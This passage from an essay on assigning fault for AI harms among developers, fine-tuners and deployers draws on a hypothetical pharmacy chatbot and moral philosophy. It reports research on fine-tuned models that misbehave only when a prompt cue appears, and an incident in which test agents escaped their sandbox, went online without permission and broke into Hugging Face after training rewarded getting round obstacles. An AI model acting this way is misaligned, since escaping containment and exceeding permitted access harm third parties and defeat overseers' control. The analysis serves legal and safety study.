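The teaching control also failed here, because GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset misbehaved when the test question mentioned an educational purpose. Later training on harmless examples didn't fully solve the problem either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported that 200 such examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out after 10,000 by including the right cue in the prompt.

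An investigator should replay the question under the chain's real instructions, because a fine-tuned model can pass every standard test and still fail inside one particular product. A clean test report from the fine-tuner shows only how the model behaved in the fine-tuner's laboratory. The chain may have innocently supplied the cue that triggered the failure, perhaps by asking for every answer in the layout of a prescription label.

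### A trigger and a disposition

The models in these experiments behaved well before the fine-tuning and badly afterwards, which suggests that the fine-tuner caused the failure. The fine-tuner could reply, with some evidence, that it taught the model only one narrow thing and that everything else must have come from the base model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause of the misbehavior inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and built it from the activity that GPT-4o's original training text produced. One feature, which they associated with toxic characters in that text, became much more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Artificially increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave without any fine-tuning, and suppressing it in the harmfully fine-tuned models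 made them behave better. The team suggests that fine-tuning may draw on something already present in the original model.

Li and colleagues argue that the misbehaviour spreads from the training examples to whatever the base model represents as similar to them, and they reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training data inside the base model, before any fine-tuning, and compared this with how badly the fine-tuned model answered it. Questions nearer the training data got worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. The two teams disagree about the mechanism, but in both accounts the base model's earlier training helps determine where the misbehaviour spreads.

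Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in how well it later behaved on different questions. They add that the base model cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning one model on different harmful datasets gives different results for the same questions. Prediction is also weaker evidence of causation than intervention. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes closer to an intervention, in a small artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the training data. For harder tasks, how far a narrow bad lesson spread seemed to depend on how much of the bad behaviour was in the model's original training data.

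So "the fine-tuner did it" and "the model was prone to it" can both be true. In the notation used for the two misprints, let F be 1 if the fine-tuner's examples teach the bad habit, B be 1 if the base model is of the kind that spreads it, and E be 1 if the error appears:

E = F and B

In the misprint example, either fault was enough. Here the error needs both F and B, so changing either one removes it, and each is a cause under the ordinary but-for test. If the error also needs a cue in the chain's instructions, the equation gains a third term and the chain becomes a but-for cause too. The equation is a simplification because real models are probabilistic, but it shows why a developer cannot clear itself by proving that its model behaved well until someone fine-tuned it, or a fine-tuner by showing that the base model contributed to the error. Whether either company could have foreseen the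 combination belongs to the separate inquiry into fault.

### What a developer can do before release

If a disposition can come from the base model's training data, the developer might prevent some later failures by changing that data. Researchers can test this properly only by training models from scratch, which few can afford.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights after removing documents about aspects of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the main training text, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on some 300 million word fragments of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models that relied on safety training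 added afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the question. They also suspect that filtering works for knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, such as a tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to mislead.

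For propensities, adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about AI systems. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent, and adding made-up documents about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9 percent. After identical safety training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the added documents. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not reflect what the models would do in a real product.

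Both studies support the claim that the effects of a developer's choice of training text can persist after later parties change the model, but they provide little evidence about medicines. A developer can hardly remove all text about doses from the training data of a model that people will consult about their health. It could try to remove unreliable text, but someone would have to test whether that helped. An investigator will rarely be able to run the test for one injury, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, and commercial models are far larger. The estimate for the developer's "safer alternative" will therefore often come from published experiments and be less certain than the figures for the other two layers.

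### Automated failure attribution

Some products use several agents in sequence. The pharmacy might use one to identify the medicine, another to look up the dose and a third to write the reply. Finding the agent that made the mistake can mean reading hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried using language models to find it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test, a dataset called Who&When, drawn from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. It defines a *decisive error* as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest is chosen. Three experts labelled the 184 failures, spending 23 to 31 hours each, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own first answers.

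The models fell far short of matching the experts' final labels. They named the right agent most often, 53.5 percent of the time, when shown the entire log at once. They found the exact step most often, 14.2 percent of the time, when they went through the log one step at a time. A year later, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) still gave the best accuracy for the exact step as about 14 percent, and *ReplayRCA* (October 2026) describes the reported accuracies as still low.

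A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, does not rely on experts' opinions. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted an error and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so they knew the cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that methods now get nearly all the single-agent cases right, but the multi-agent ones remain hard. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies surface cues in the dataset that can reveal the answer, so a model may score well by finding the inserted error without understanding why the run failed.

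Even a perfect tool of this kind would answer only part of the pharmacy's question, because by convention it looks for the earliest decisive error and passes over a later agent that should have caught the mistake. Shah notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it was decided, and recommends changing steps and rerunning them rather than asking a model to judge from the log. The tools also trace the failure to an agent rather than a company. If a tool picks out the agent that looked up the dose, the investigator still has to swap that agent's base model, fine-tuning and instructions one at a time, as before. These tools are good for deciding where to start looking, but they are too inaccurate at present to justify making anyone pay damages.

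### When the test cannot be run or repeated

Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) shows that this can leave the cause of a failure ambiguous when the full inputs would largely settle it. If the pharmacy's log shows a dose of 50 but not the database entry the model read, nobody can tell whether the model misread the entry or the entry was wrong. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes embedding traces of each agent's contribution in the text as the system generates it, so that an investigator could recover them without a log. This would help with future systems but not with a conversation that has already taken place.

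Outside services can also make failures hard to reproduce. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports on attempts to reproduce 536 failures. Restoring the recorded history up to the point of failure worked better than restarting the task, but many attempts still came out differently. In one, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeat. Saving the outside replies and feeding them back to the model removes this source of variation. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats identifying which archived failures can be reconstructed faithfully enough to analyse as a preliminary step, and an investigator would do well to take that step before announcing causes.

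Some results fail to repeat even when nothing is missing. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same models twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and several went wrong in one run but not the other. Retraining the pharmacy's model once could therefore clear or implicate the fine-tuner by chance. The measure can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate of misbehaviour depends on who grades the answers, the threshold they set and the questions they ask, and that two models with the same rate may misbehave in quite different ways. Grading is easier in the pharmacy inquiry because a pharmacist can check a dose against a reference book. The inquiry should still count overdoses, underdoses and mix-ups between medicines separately, since different layers may be responsible for different errors.

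Retired models pose a harder problem. Once OpenAI retires a base model, only OpenAI could repeat a test on the versions that its customers fine-tuned, and only if it has kept the weights. Investigators can still test a model that the fine-tuner downloaded, as long as someone keeps a copy. If the original is gone, they can try the nearest surviving version, but similar models can react very differently to the same examples. If the substitute gives the right dose, that is only weak evidence that the original was not at fault.

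## Capacity and fault: what each party could know and control

Suppose the tests show that the wrong dose needed both the fine-tuner's examples and a weakness in the base model. Both companies then helped cause the injury, but neither is at fault for that reason alone. Since Aristotle, philosophers have recognised two main excuses for causing harm, that the person couldn't help it and that they didn't know. It is therefore fair to blame a company only if it meets both a *control condition* and a *knowledge condition*.

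### When the excuses fail

Ignorance and lack of control do not excuse someone who is to blame for them. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer on the night of the wreck, but he could have chosen not to drink. Philosophers call this *tracing* because they trace the blame back to an earlier moment when the person still had control. The pharmacy chain could not have corrected the answer in the seconds before the customer read it, but it had already decided to launch the service without a pharmacist. Likewise, ignorance excuses a company only if it could not reasonably have found out.

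In an essay on negligence, Hart asked whether the person failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether this particular person could have taken them, given their actual capacities. Moral blame requires a yes to both questions, but the civil law of negligence generally asks only the first. In an English case of 1837, a farmer's badly built haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the judgement of a prudent person. A fine-tuner with two employees and no medical knowledge could therefore be legally negligent even if it did its best. It might also deserve moral blame for selling a medical model at all.

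For a company, Hart's second question is about means rather than mental abilities:

| | Information | Skill | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, its own test results, complaints from other customers | AI researchers, perhaps no pharmacists | Original weights; live traffic if it hosts the model | Usually the most |
| Fine-tuner | Its examples, and how the model behaved before and after | Training and testing models, some medicine | Adapted model and training examples | Varies; often a small firm |
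| Pharmacy chain | Its customers, its medicines, its own complaints | Pharmacists, perhaps no AI engineers | Instructions, filters, conversations | Enough to employ pharmacists |

A national chain could fill most of the gaps in its row, so they hardly excuse it. A village pharmacy that bought the same service has a better excuse because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, some small companies that serve customers directly lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. But the pharmacy still controlled whether to offer the service.

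A company's knowledge is also hard to define. One engineer may have noticed that the model confused two medicines, while the manager who approved its release did not know. In a 1987 case about a bank, a US appeals court approved treating a company's knowledge as the sum of what its employees know. That seems too harsh as a test of blame, since nobody can act on facts scattered among thousands of people. A fairer test is whether a reasonably well-run company would have passed the engineer's observation on to the manager.

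### How much developers disclose

How much fine-tuners and deployers can know about the base model depends largely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for openness. Its indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself and its use after release, and each specifies what a company must disclose to satisfy it. The research team asked the companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information itself for six of them.

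The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how their models were used and with what effects. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If the developer advertised a score of 95 percent on a pharmacy exam, the chain could not tell whether the training data had included the answers.

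The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies it had not scored before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and a fine-tuner needs that figure to work out whether it has crossed the European Commission's one-third threshold.

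Wan and colleagues measured public disclosure, but a large customer may learn more under a contract. They found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, so a deployer's ignorance can partly result from its choice of supplier. Secrecy may excuse the chain for not knowing why the model got doses wrong, but its pharmacists could have discovered the errors by asking the model some questions.

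The injured customer knows even less than the companies in the chain. Mozilla (2025) proposes that these companies share responsibility where a claimant can show fault, with rules that ease or shift the burden of proof and give claimants access to evidence. Without such rules, fault might be hardest to prove against the company that kept the worst records.

### The price of finding out

To decide whether a company took enough care, American juries consider how likely an injury was, how severe it would be and what precautions were available, as Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand put these factors into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

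B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss.

The pharmacy service handles 4,000 conversations a day and gives 30 wrong doses per 1,000 conversations, or 120 a day. Suppose that one wrong dose in 50,000 leads to a loss of $1,000,000 and the rest do no harm. The expected loss is then $20 per wrong dose, or $2,400 a day. Suppose also that only 1,000 of the day's conversations mention a dose, and that a pharmacist costs $60 an hour, needs two minutes to check a conversation and catches every error.

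| Precaution | Cost per day | Expected loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists read all 4,000 conversations | $8,000 | $2,400 |
| Pharmacists read the 1,000 that mention a dose | $2,000 | $2,400 |

By Hand's formula, the chain was careless not to have pharmacists read the conversations that mentioned doses, but it did not need to have them read every conversation. If the chain had honestly believed that the service gave only one wrong dose per 1,000 conversations, it would have put the expected loss at $80 a day, and no human check would have seemed worth paying for.

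Whether the chain was at fault then depends on whether it should have known the true error rate. A pharmacist could have tested the service with 300 questions about doses in ten hours. At an error rate of 12 percent, about 36 of the answers would have been wrong. The test would have cost $600, so the chain can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

Abungu cites the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that precautions against physical injury should go as far as is reasonably possible, even beyond the point where costs and benefits balance. On that view, the chain could not defend a missing check merely by showing that the check would have cost slightly more than the injuries.

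### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Hand's P is the probability of harm as a reasonable person would have judged it beforehand, so a company can argue that nobody could have predicted this particular failure. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whose work Abungu describes, take the argument further. They hold that nobody can reliably forecast all the ways a learning system might do harm, so developers and operators can't know which tests would be enough.

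Abungu replies that a company needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not how it came about. Much of American negligence law already works this way. In an example from the scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

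Foreseeability can still defeat a claim at three stages. A judge may decide that the defendant owed the claimant no duty because the injury was unforeseeable. If the case continues, a jury considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding whether the injury was too remote from that carelessness. In states such as New York, judges look closely at the facts of each case when they decide about duty, so a developer can have a claim thrown out by arguing that no one could have predicted the exact malfunction. Abungu would change only the judge's decision. A judge would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's autonomous agent.

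In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. The developer could still persuade a jury that it had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care.

Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers choose unpredictability. They could use simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better. It would therefore be unfair to let the unpredictability excuse them from liability. This argument is less convincing for a conversational service, since a decision tree cannot hold a conversation about medicines and the only real alternative was not to sell the product. Even so, the developer sold the product knowing that it could not fully predict its behaviour.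 The fine-tuner and the chain also knew this, or should have, so the reasoning extends to them, although Abungu applies it only to developers.

One objection is that this approach makes nearly every injury foreseeable, because almost any injury involving an AI agent results from misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Keating and Dilan Esper make the related argument that, in negligence generally, a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries produces no extra care, because people can't guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that the proposal covers only personal injury, and that the jury would still consider foreseeability when assessing carelessness and remoteness.

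That is a good answer for the judge's decision, but the jury then has to decide how broadly to describe the harm. A sensible rule would be to describe it narrowly enough to suggest a precaution. "A medical chatbot might state the wrong dose" suggests testing doses and having a pharmacist check them, while "an AI model might hurt someone" suggests only not releasing the model. Under this rule, the customer's injury was foreseeable to the fine-tuner and the chain even if the chain caused the error in a way nobody would have suspected, by asking for answers laid out like a prescription label.

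### Reasonable care along the chain

If we ask what each company could foresee, we may miss dangers created by the combination of their choices, such as the fine-tuner's brief answers and the chain's instruction not to refer customers to a doctor.

*Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) proposes a systems theory of foreseeability, reasonable care and causal responsibility for chains of developers, fine-tuners and deployers. Systems thinking about accidents comes largely from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that complex systems can fail without any part breaking, because nobody kept the interactions between the parts within safe limits. Keeping them there requires someone who sets the limits, can enforce them, and gets feedback on whether they are holding.

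To avoid negligence, a company must therefore take care over its connections with other companies as well as its own layer. The fine-tuner could easily predict that a customer would add instructions, even though it did not have to predict the chain's exact ones, so it should have said that making the model briefer had removed some of its warnings. The chain should have tested the combination, since only the chain had the complete system. The developer should have given both of them a way to report errors, and someone should have read the reports.

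Fraser argues in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* that until there is meaningful regulation, lawyers need to update how they think about fault and find suitable grounds for claims in existing law. The systems approach helps because it lets them respond to the claim that "nobody could have known" by asking who should have been told. Using it to assign fault is odd, though, since Leveson and many other safety engineers want investigators to stop looking for people to blame. The approach could also spread duties so widely that every company could say another should have caught the error. To prevent that, an investigator should look for a company that received a warning, or would have received one with ordinary care, and had the power to act on it.

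### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how these ideas apply when one company is both developer and deployer. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its own models when they got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days.

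Nobody could have been expected to predict the attack's path, which ran through at least three security flaws that were unknown at the time. The kind of harm was easier to foresee. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argued that earlier tests and expert assessments had already shown such models to be capable of an attack like this. Capability alone does not make an attack likely, but there was also some evidence about likelihood. The UK AI Security Institute had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and tried to get into the system running the test.

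OpenAI had also received warnings of its own, according to its technical report, which Sabin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. It acknowledged that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response.

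Hindsight distorts such judgements, and Abungu notes that American courts ask what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. But OpenAI had the alert and the earlier observation before the break-in, so this part of the case against it does not rely on hindsight. The company would be excused if the test required it to foresee the exact path to the harm, but not if foreseeing the kind of harm were enough. Abungu's reform would not apply, because nobody suffered a personal injury.

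The systems approach explains more of what went wrong. One team had seen the behaviour, another received the alert, and the training process was rewarding similar conduct. These people all worked for the same firm, so no contract or trade secret kept them from sharing what they knew. The developer, the fine-tuner and the pharmacy chain would find it much harder to combine such warnings.

OpenAI also had control. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in August that the company was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. American courts may allow later precautions as evidence that a precaution was feasible, if that is disputed, but they generally don't accept them as proof of earlier carelessness.

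Two lawsuits allege fault. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest group sued in September on the ground that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. California sued in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told state officials of more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the complaint singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI may have a fair complaint, but this is a risky defence. If every laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly call it unforeseeable, and courts have often held that an entire industry's usual practice was not careful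 enough.

### Blaming the nearest person

Blaming the Hugging Face incident on whoever was on call on June 27 would be an easy mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of mistake in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

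Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Those who blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation paid too little attention to the display's designers.

The same thing can happen in medicine. *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) argues that when software recommends a treatment and a doctor only checks it, the doctor remains legally answerable without understanding or controlling how the software reached its recommendation. A pharmacist who had to approve 4,000 conversations a day would be in that position. Her signature on an answer would show that the chain had made her answerable for it, whether or not she had had time to read it.

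The person in the crumple zone is sometimes at fault. In the Uber case, the safety driver was watching a video on her phone shortly before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. But it also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and did little to keep the remaining person alert. Safety researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber could therefore have foreseen the driver's distraction, and her fault does not reduce the company's.

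### When everyone took care

Sometimes a thorough inquiry finds no fault. Suppose the developer tested its model and published the weaknesses it found. The fine-tuner had experts review its examples, then tested the model on 3,000 questions about doses and found no errors. The chain had pharmacists approve every dose. One of them followed every professional rule but approved an answer that was wrong because of a rare interaction that no reference book mentioned.

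This can happen without anyone being careless. If the model gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, 3,000 tests have about a 74 percent chance of finding no errors (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). At 1,000 doses a day, the model will produce a wrong one about every ten days, and pharmacists will occasionally miss one.

We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they control it. In a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible. Since society will not give up such machines, he concluded, it faces a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and nobody is answerable.

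One reply is that such gaps are rare. Matthias moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible". The fine-tuner in the example could not have predicted which dose would be wrong, but anyone who understood its tests would have known that the tests could not rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. Selling the model anyway was a choice, and people can ask whether it was justified. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, similarly asks those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when gaps arise. Most of the alleged gaps in the pharmacy case would probably disappear once an investigator asked who decided what, and when. But if the companies disclosed the remaining risk and the service was still safer than the alternatives, launching it was not a fault, and a small gap remains.

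The other reply is that the gap is harmless. Königs also doubts that the bad consequences would follow, and people already live with blameless accidents, such as a healthy-looking tree that falls on a car. John Danaher has argued both sides. In 2016 he warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a machine, find no suitable target and may turn on a scapegoat, which would create the crumple zone Elish describes. He later suggested that some gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of blame for it.

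The harmless view is right that nobody should be blamed when nobody did wrong, and blaming the pharmacist anyway would be unfair. But the customer has still lost $1,000,000, and the absence of blame doesn't explain why she should bear that loss.

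## Outcome responsibility: the case for answering for harm without fault

Tony Honoré thought people must answer for harm they have caused even if they took every care. In his view, the harm is theirs, just as an achievement would have been. He made the case in a 1988 essay, *Responsibility and Luck*, developed it in a 1998 lecture on victims of circumstance, and reprinted the essay in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999). Most of his examples are individuals, such as motorists and politicians, and the argument is easiest to judge in those cases.

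### To act is to bet

The main argument has five steps:

1. Nobody knows for certain how an action will turn out, so choosing to act is a kind of bet.
2. What a person has done includes how it turned out, whether or not they meant it to.
3. When an action turns out well, the person gets credit for it, even if luck helped.
4. A person who keeps the credit for good outcomes must accept the discredit for bad ones.
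5. This is fair to anyone with ordinary abilities, because over time they will gain more than they lose.

Honoré uses "bet" for ordinary actions as well as for conspicuous gambles such as Neville Chamberlain's signing of the Munich agreement. A competent motorist who sets out from Oxford for Glasgow will probably arrive, but the journey still depends on the roads, other drivers and luck.

The second step is that a description of what someone did can include things they did not intend. Oedipus meant to kill a man in a quarrel, and the man was his father, so Oedipus killed his father. If a motorist accidentally runs someone over and that person dies, the motorist has killed them. Honoré requires only that the action was intentional in some respect, and the motorist did intend to drive.

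The credit need not be moral. A business manager gets credit when the market moves the right way, and fans blame a footballer for missing an open goal without thinking him wicked. Honoré's fourth step is the principle of taking the rough with the smooth. Someone who controls a situation that may bring gain or loss is entitled to the gain but must take the risk of the loss. Lawyers developed this principle for sales, transfers of property and employers' liability. Honoré thinks it is also a principle of distributive justice, although philosophers seldom mention it.

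The last step depends on how often people fail. Suppose that an activity earns $10 when it goes well and costs $500 when it goes badly. Someone who fails once in 100 attempts gains on average

0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $500 = $4.90

per attempt. Someone who fails three times in 100 loses an average of $5.30 under the same rules. The break-even point is a failure rate of just under 2 percent. Honoré believed that people with a general capacity to make sensible decisions are normally on the right side of such a line.

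Honoré had a second argument, which doesn't depend on anyone benefiting overall. Outcomes make up most of a person's history, and if people could not count unintended results as their own, they would have to think of themselves as objects that things happen to. His best example is the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who wrote to the public prosecutor from detention asking for his release. Havel thought he had phrased the letter cleverly, but he had come close to saying what the authorities wanted to hear. They released him and used the letter to discredit him. He blamed the circumstances until he was in detention again five years later, when he accepted that the mistake was his and felt that this restored the connection between his present and past selves.

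The two arguments support different conclusions. Ewing (2015), in *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited*, explains the difference with a distinction from T. M. Scanlon. A person is *attributively* responsible for something if others may assess them on the basis of it, and *substantively* responsible if they owe something to others or have to bear a burden. Havel's story is about attributive responsibility, since the letter would have been his even if nobody had asked him to do anything about it. Questions of fairness arise mainly when someone has to bear a burden, and the betting argument is an attempt to answer them. Ewing thinks Honoré failed to separate the two kinds of responsibility, and so mistakenly tried to prove that outcome responsibility as a whole is like a fair lottery.

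### Neither blame nor a duty to pay

Honoré's claim is modest. In one of his examples, a motorist runs over a pedestrian who darted into the road and was entirely at fault. The motorist must still stop, call an ambulance and help until it arrives. Honoré adds that the motorist, unless wholly insensitive, will also feel and express regret. He accepts that the motorist has less responsibility than a careless one would, and that the law may not enforce even this much. In other cases, an apology may be all that is due.

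A duty to compensate requires more than outcome responsibility. According to Honoré, quoted in Gardner's *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (2001), the extra element is sometimes fault, while for strict liability it is usually that the conduct carried a special risk of the kind of harm that happened. An explosives company whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall meets the special-risk condition, but someone who accidentally trips a stranger does not, and so owes no damages.

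The political philosopher David Miller drew a similar line in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), which divides responsibility for a bad situation into three kinds. *Outcome responsibility* is about whether the gains and losses from an action belong to the person who acted. *Moral responsibility* is about whether that person deserves praise or blame. *Remedial responsibility* is the duty to put the situation right, and it can fall on someone who did nothing to cause it. If a doctor is passing when the motorist hits the pedestrian, she should treat the injuries because she is the one who can. The motorist has outcome responsibility without moral responsibility, and his share of the remedy may be to do what the doctor tells him. Miller holds that if someone produced a harm, that is a good reason to have them repair it, but other reasons can outweigh it.

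### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of harm without fault in a 1976 paper on moral luck, the idea that matters outside our control can affect how we should be judged. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observed that the driver will feel something that no spectator feels, not even a passenger in the cab. A spectator regrets that the child died, while the driver regrets that *he* killed the child, and may badly want to make up for it. Williams called this *agent-regret*. Other people will rightly try to console the driver by telling him that it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he accepted this at once.

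Honoré can use this as evidence that people do treat harm they caused without fault as their own. An opponent can answer that the feeling is natural but mistaken, like the guilt that disaster survivors feel towards the dead.

Adams has a good reply to this, based on an example from Thomas Nagel. A man tries to rescue someone from a burning building, slips, and drops the person from a twelfth-storey window. He has no reason to feel guilty. But he was trying to save that person himself, and if he felt nothing about his own part in the death, he could not have wanted very much to succeed. The painful feeling is therefore part of a motive we want rescuers to have. The same reasoning applies to the lorry driver, as long as he cared about driving without hurting anyone.

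This shows that agent-regret can be appropriate, but it does not show that the driver owes the child's parents anything.

### Owning a risk

Adams comes closer to explaining what other people can demand. He argues that blameless responsibility is possible because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose, and someone who takes such a risk may be responsible for the result.

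Adams's main example is Ed, a building contractor who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by August 15. Ed plans sensibly, but an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather makes him late. He owes the college an explanation and an apology, and under the contract he may be paid less. Adams thinks this is fair because the college left Ed free to choose his subcontractors and schedule, and people can tolerate others having that freedom only if those others accept some of the burden when things go badly. A late dormitory is also worth less to the college, which has to house its students somewhere else.

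Ed signed a contract, so his case is easy. Adams extends the idea to people who signed nothing, such as motorists, and to employers whose workers injure themselves through a moment's carelessness. Everyone makes small slips, and one that would do little harm in most places can take off a hand in a sawmill. If someone's project makes ordinary mistakes much more harmful to other people, that person should bear part of the loss, even if the injured worker has nobody else to *blame*.

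The employer argument seems to me the strongest part of Adams's case because it explains a duty to pay without fault and needs no theory about everyone's winnings over a lifetime. It also raises a problem for Honoré, because Adams denies that no-fault responsibility is mainly a causal relationship. He derives its moral force largely from people's need to count on one another, so it depends on what the parties have agreed or can reasonably expect. Adams's account gives less guidance than Honoré's when two strangers collide and neither was relying on the other for anything.

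### Duties to succeed

Both Adams and Honoré assume that people can have duties to bring something about, as well as duties to try. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since nobody can guarantee success. Nagel wrote that strict liability might have legal uses but seemed irrational as a moral position.

The legal theorist Alan Brudner objects that if people were liable for every injury they caused, they would have to take such extreme care of others that they could have no life of their own. Gardner replies that this misdescribes the duty. A duty not to injure someone is a duty to succeed in not injuring them, and taking care is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A drunk driver fulfils the duty if the pedestrian happens to stay on the pavement, and someone who spends all day wrapping a friend in cotton wool breaches it if the friend has an unheard-of allergic reaction to the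 cotton.

A duty to succeed also does not imply a duty to take endless care, because beyond some point extra care stops helping. A person crossing hot coals should not place each foot carefully, since going slowly makes the burns worse. Tightrope walkers need a great deal of care, but one who practises all afternoon may be too tired to perform in the evening. A duty to succeed can require at most the care that makes success more likely.

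Gardner also points out that ordinary negligence law already depends on outcomes. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits somebody, only that driver has committed the tort, because the law forbids injuring people *by* failing to take care. Anyone who rejects strict liability because results depend on luck therefore needs to say whether they reject negligence liability for the same reason.

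His answer to Nagel starts from what it means to try. Trying is always trying to do something, and people can try to do something only if they see some reason for doing it. If there were no reason to save a drowning man, there would be no reason to try to save him either. So reasons to try depend on reasons to succeed. But someone can have a reason to succeed without having a reason to try. A woman on a remote clifftop who watches a man drown far below has no reason to attempt a rescue, since nothing she does could help. She still has every reason to save him, which is why the situation is horrifying.

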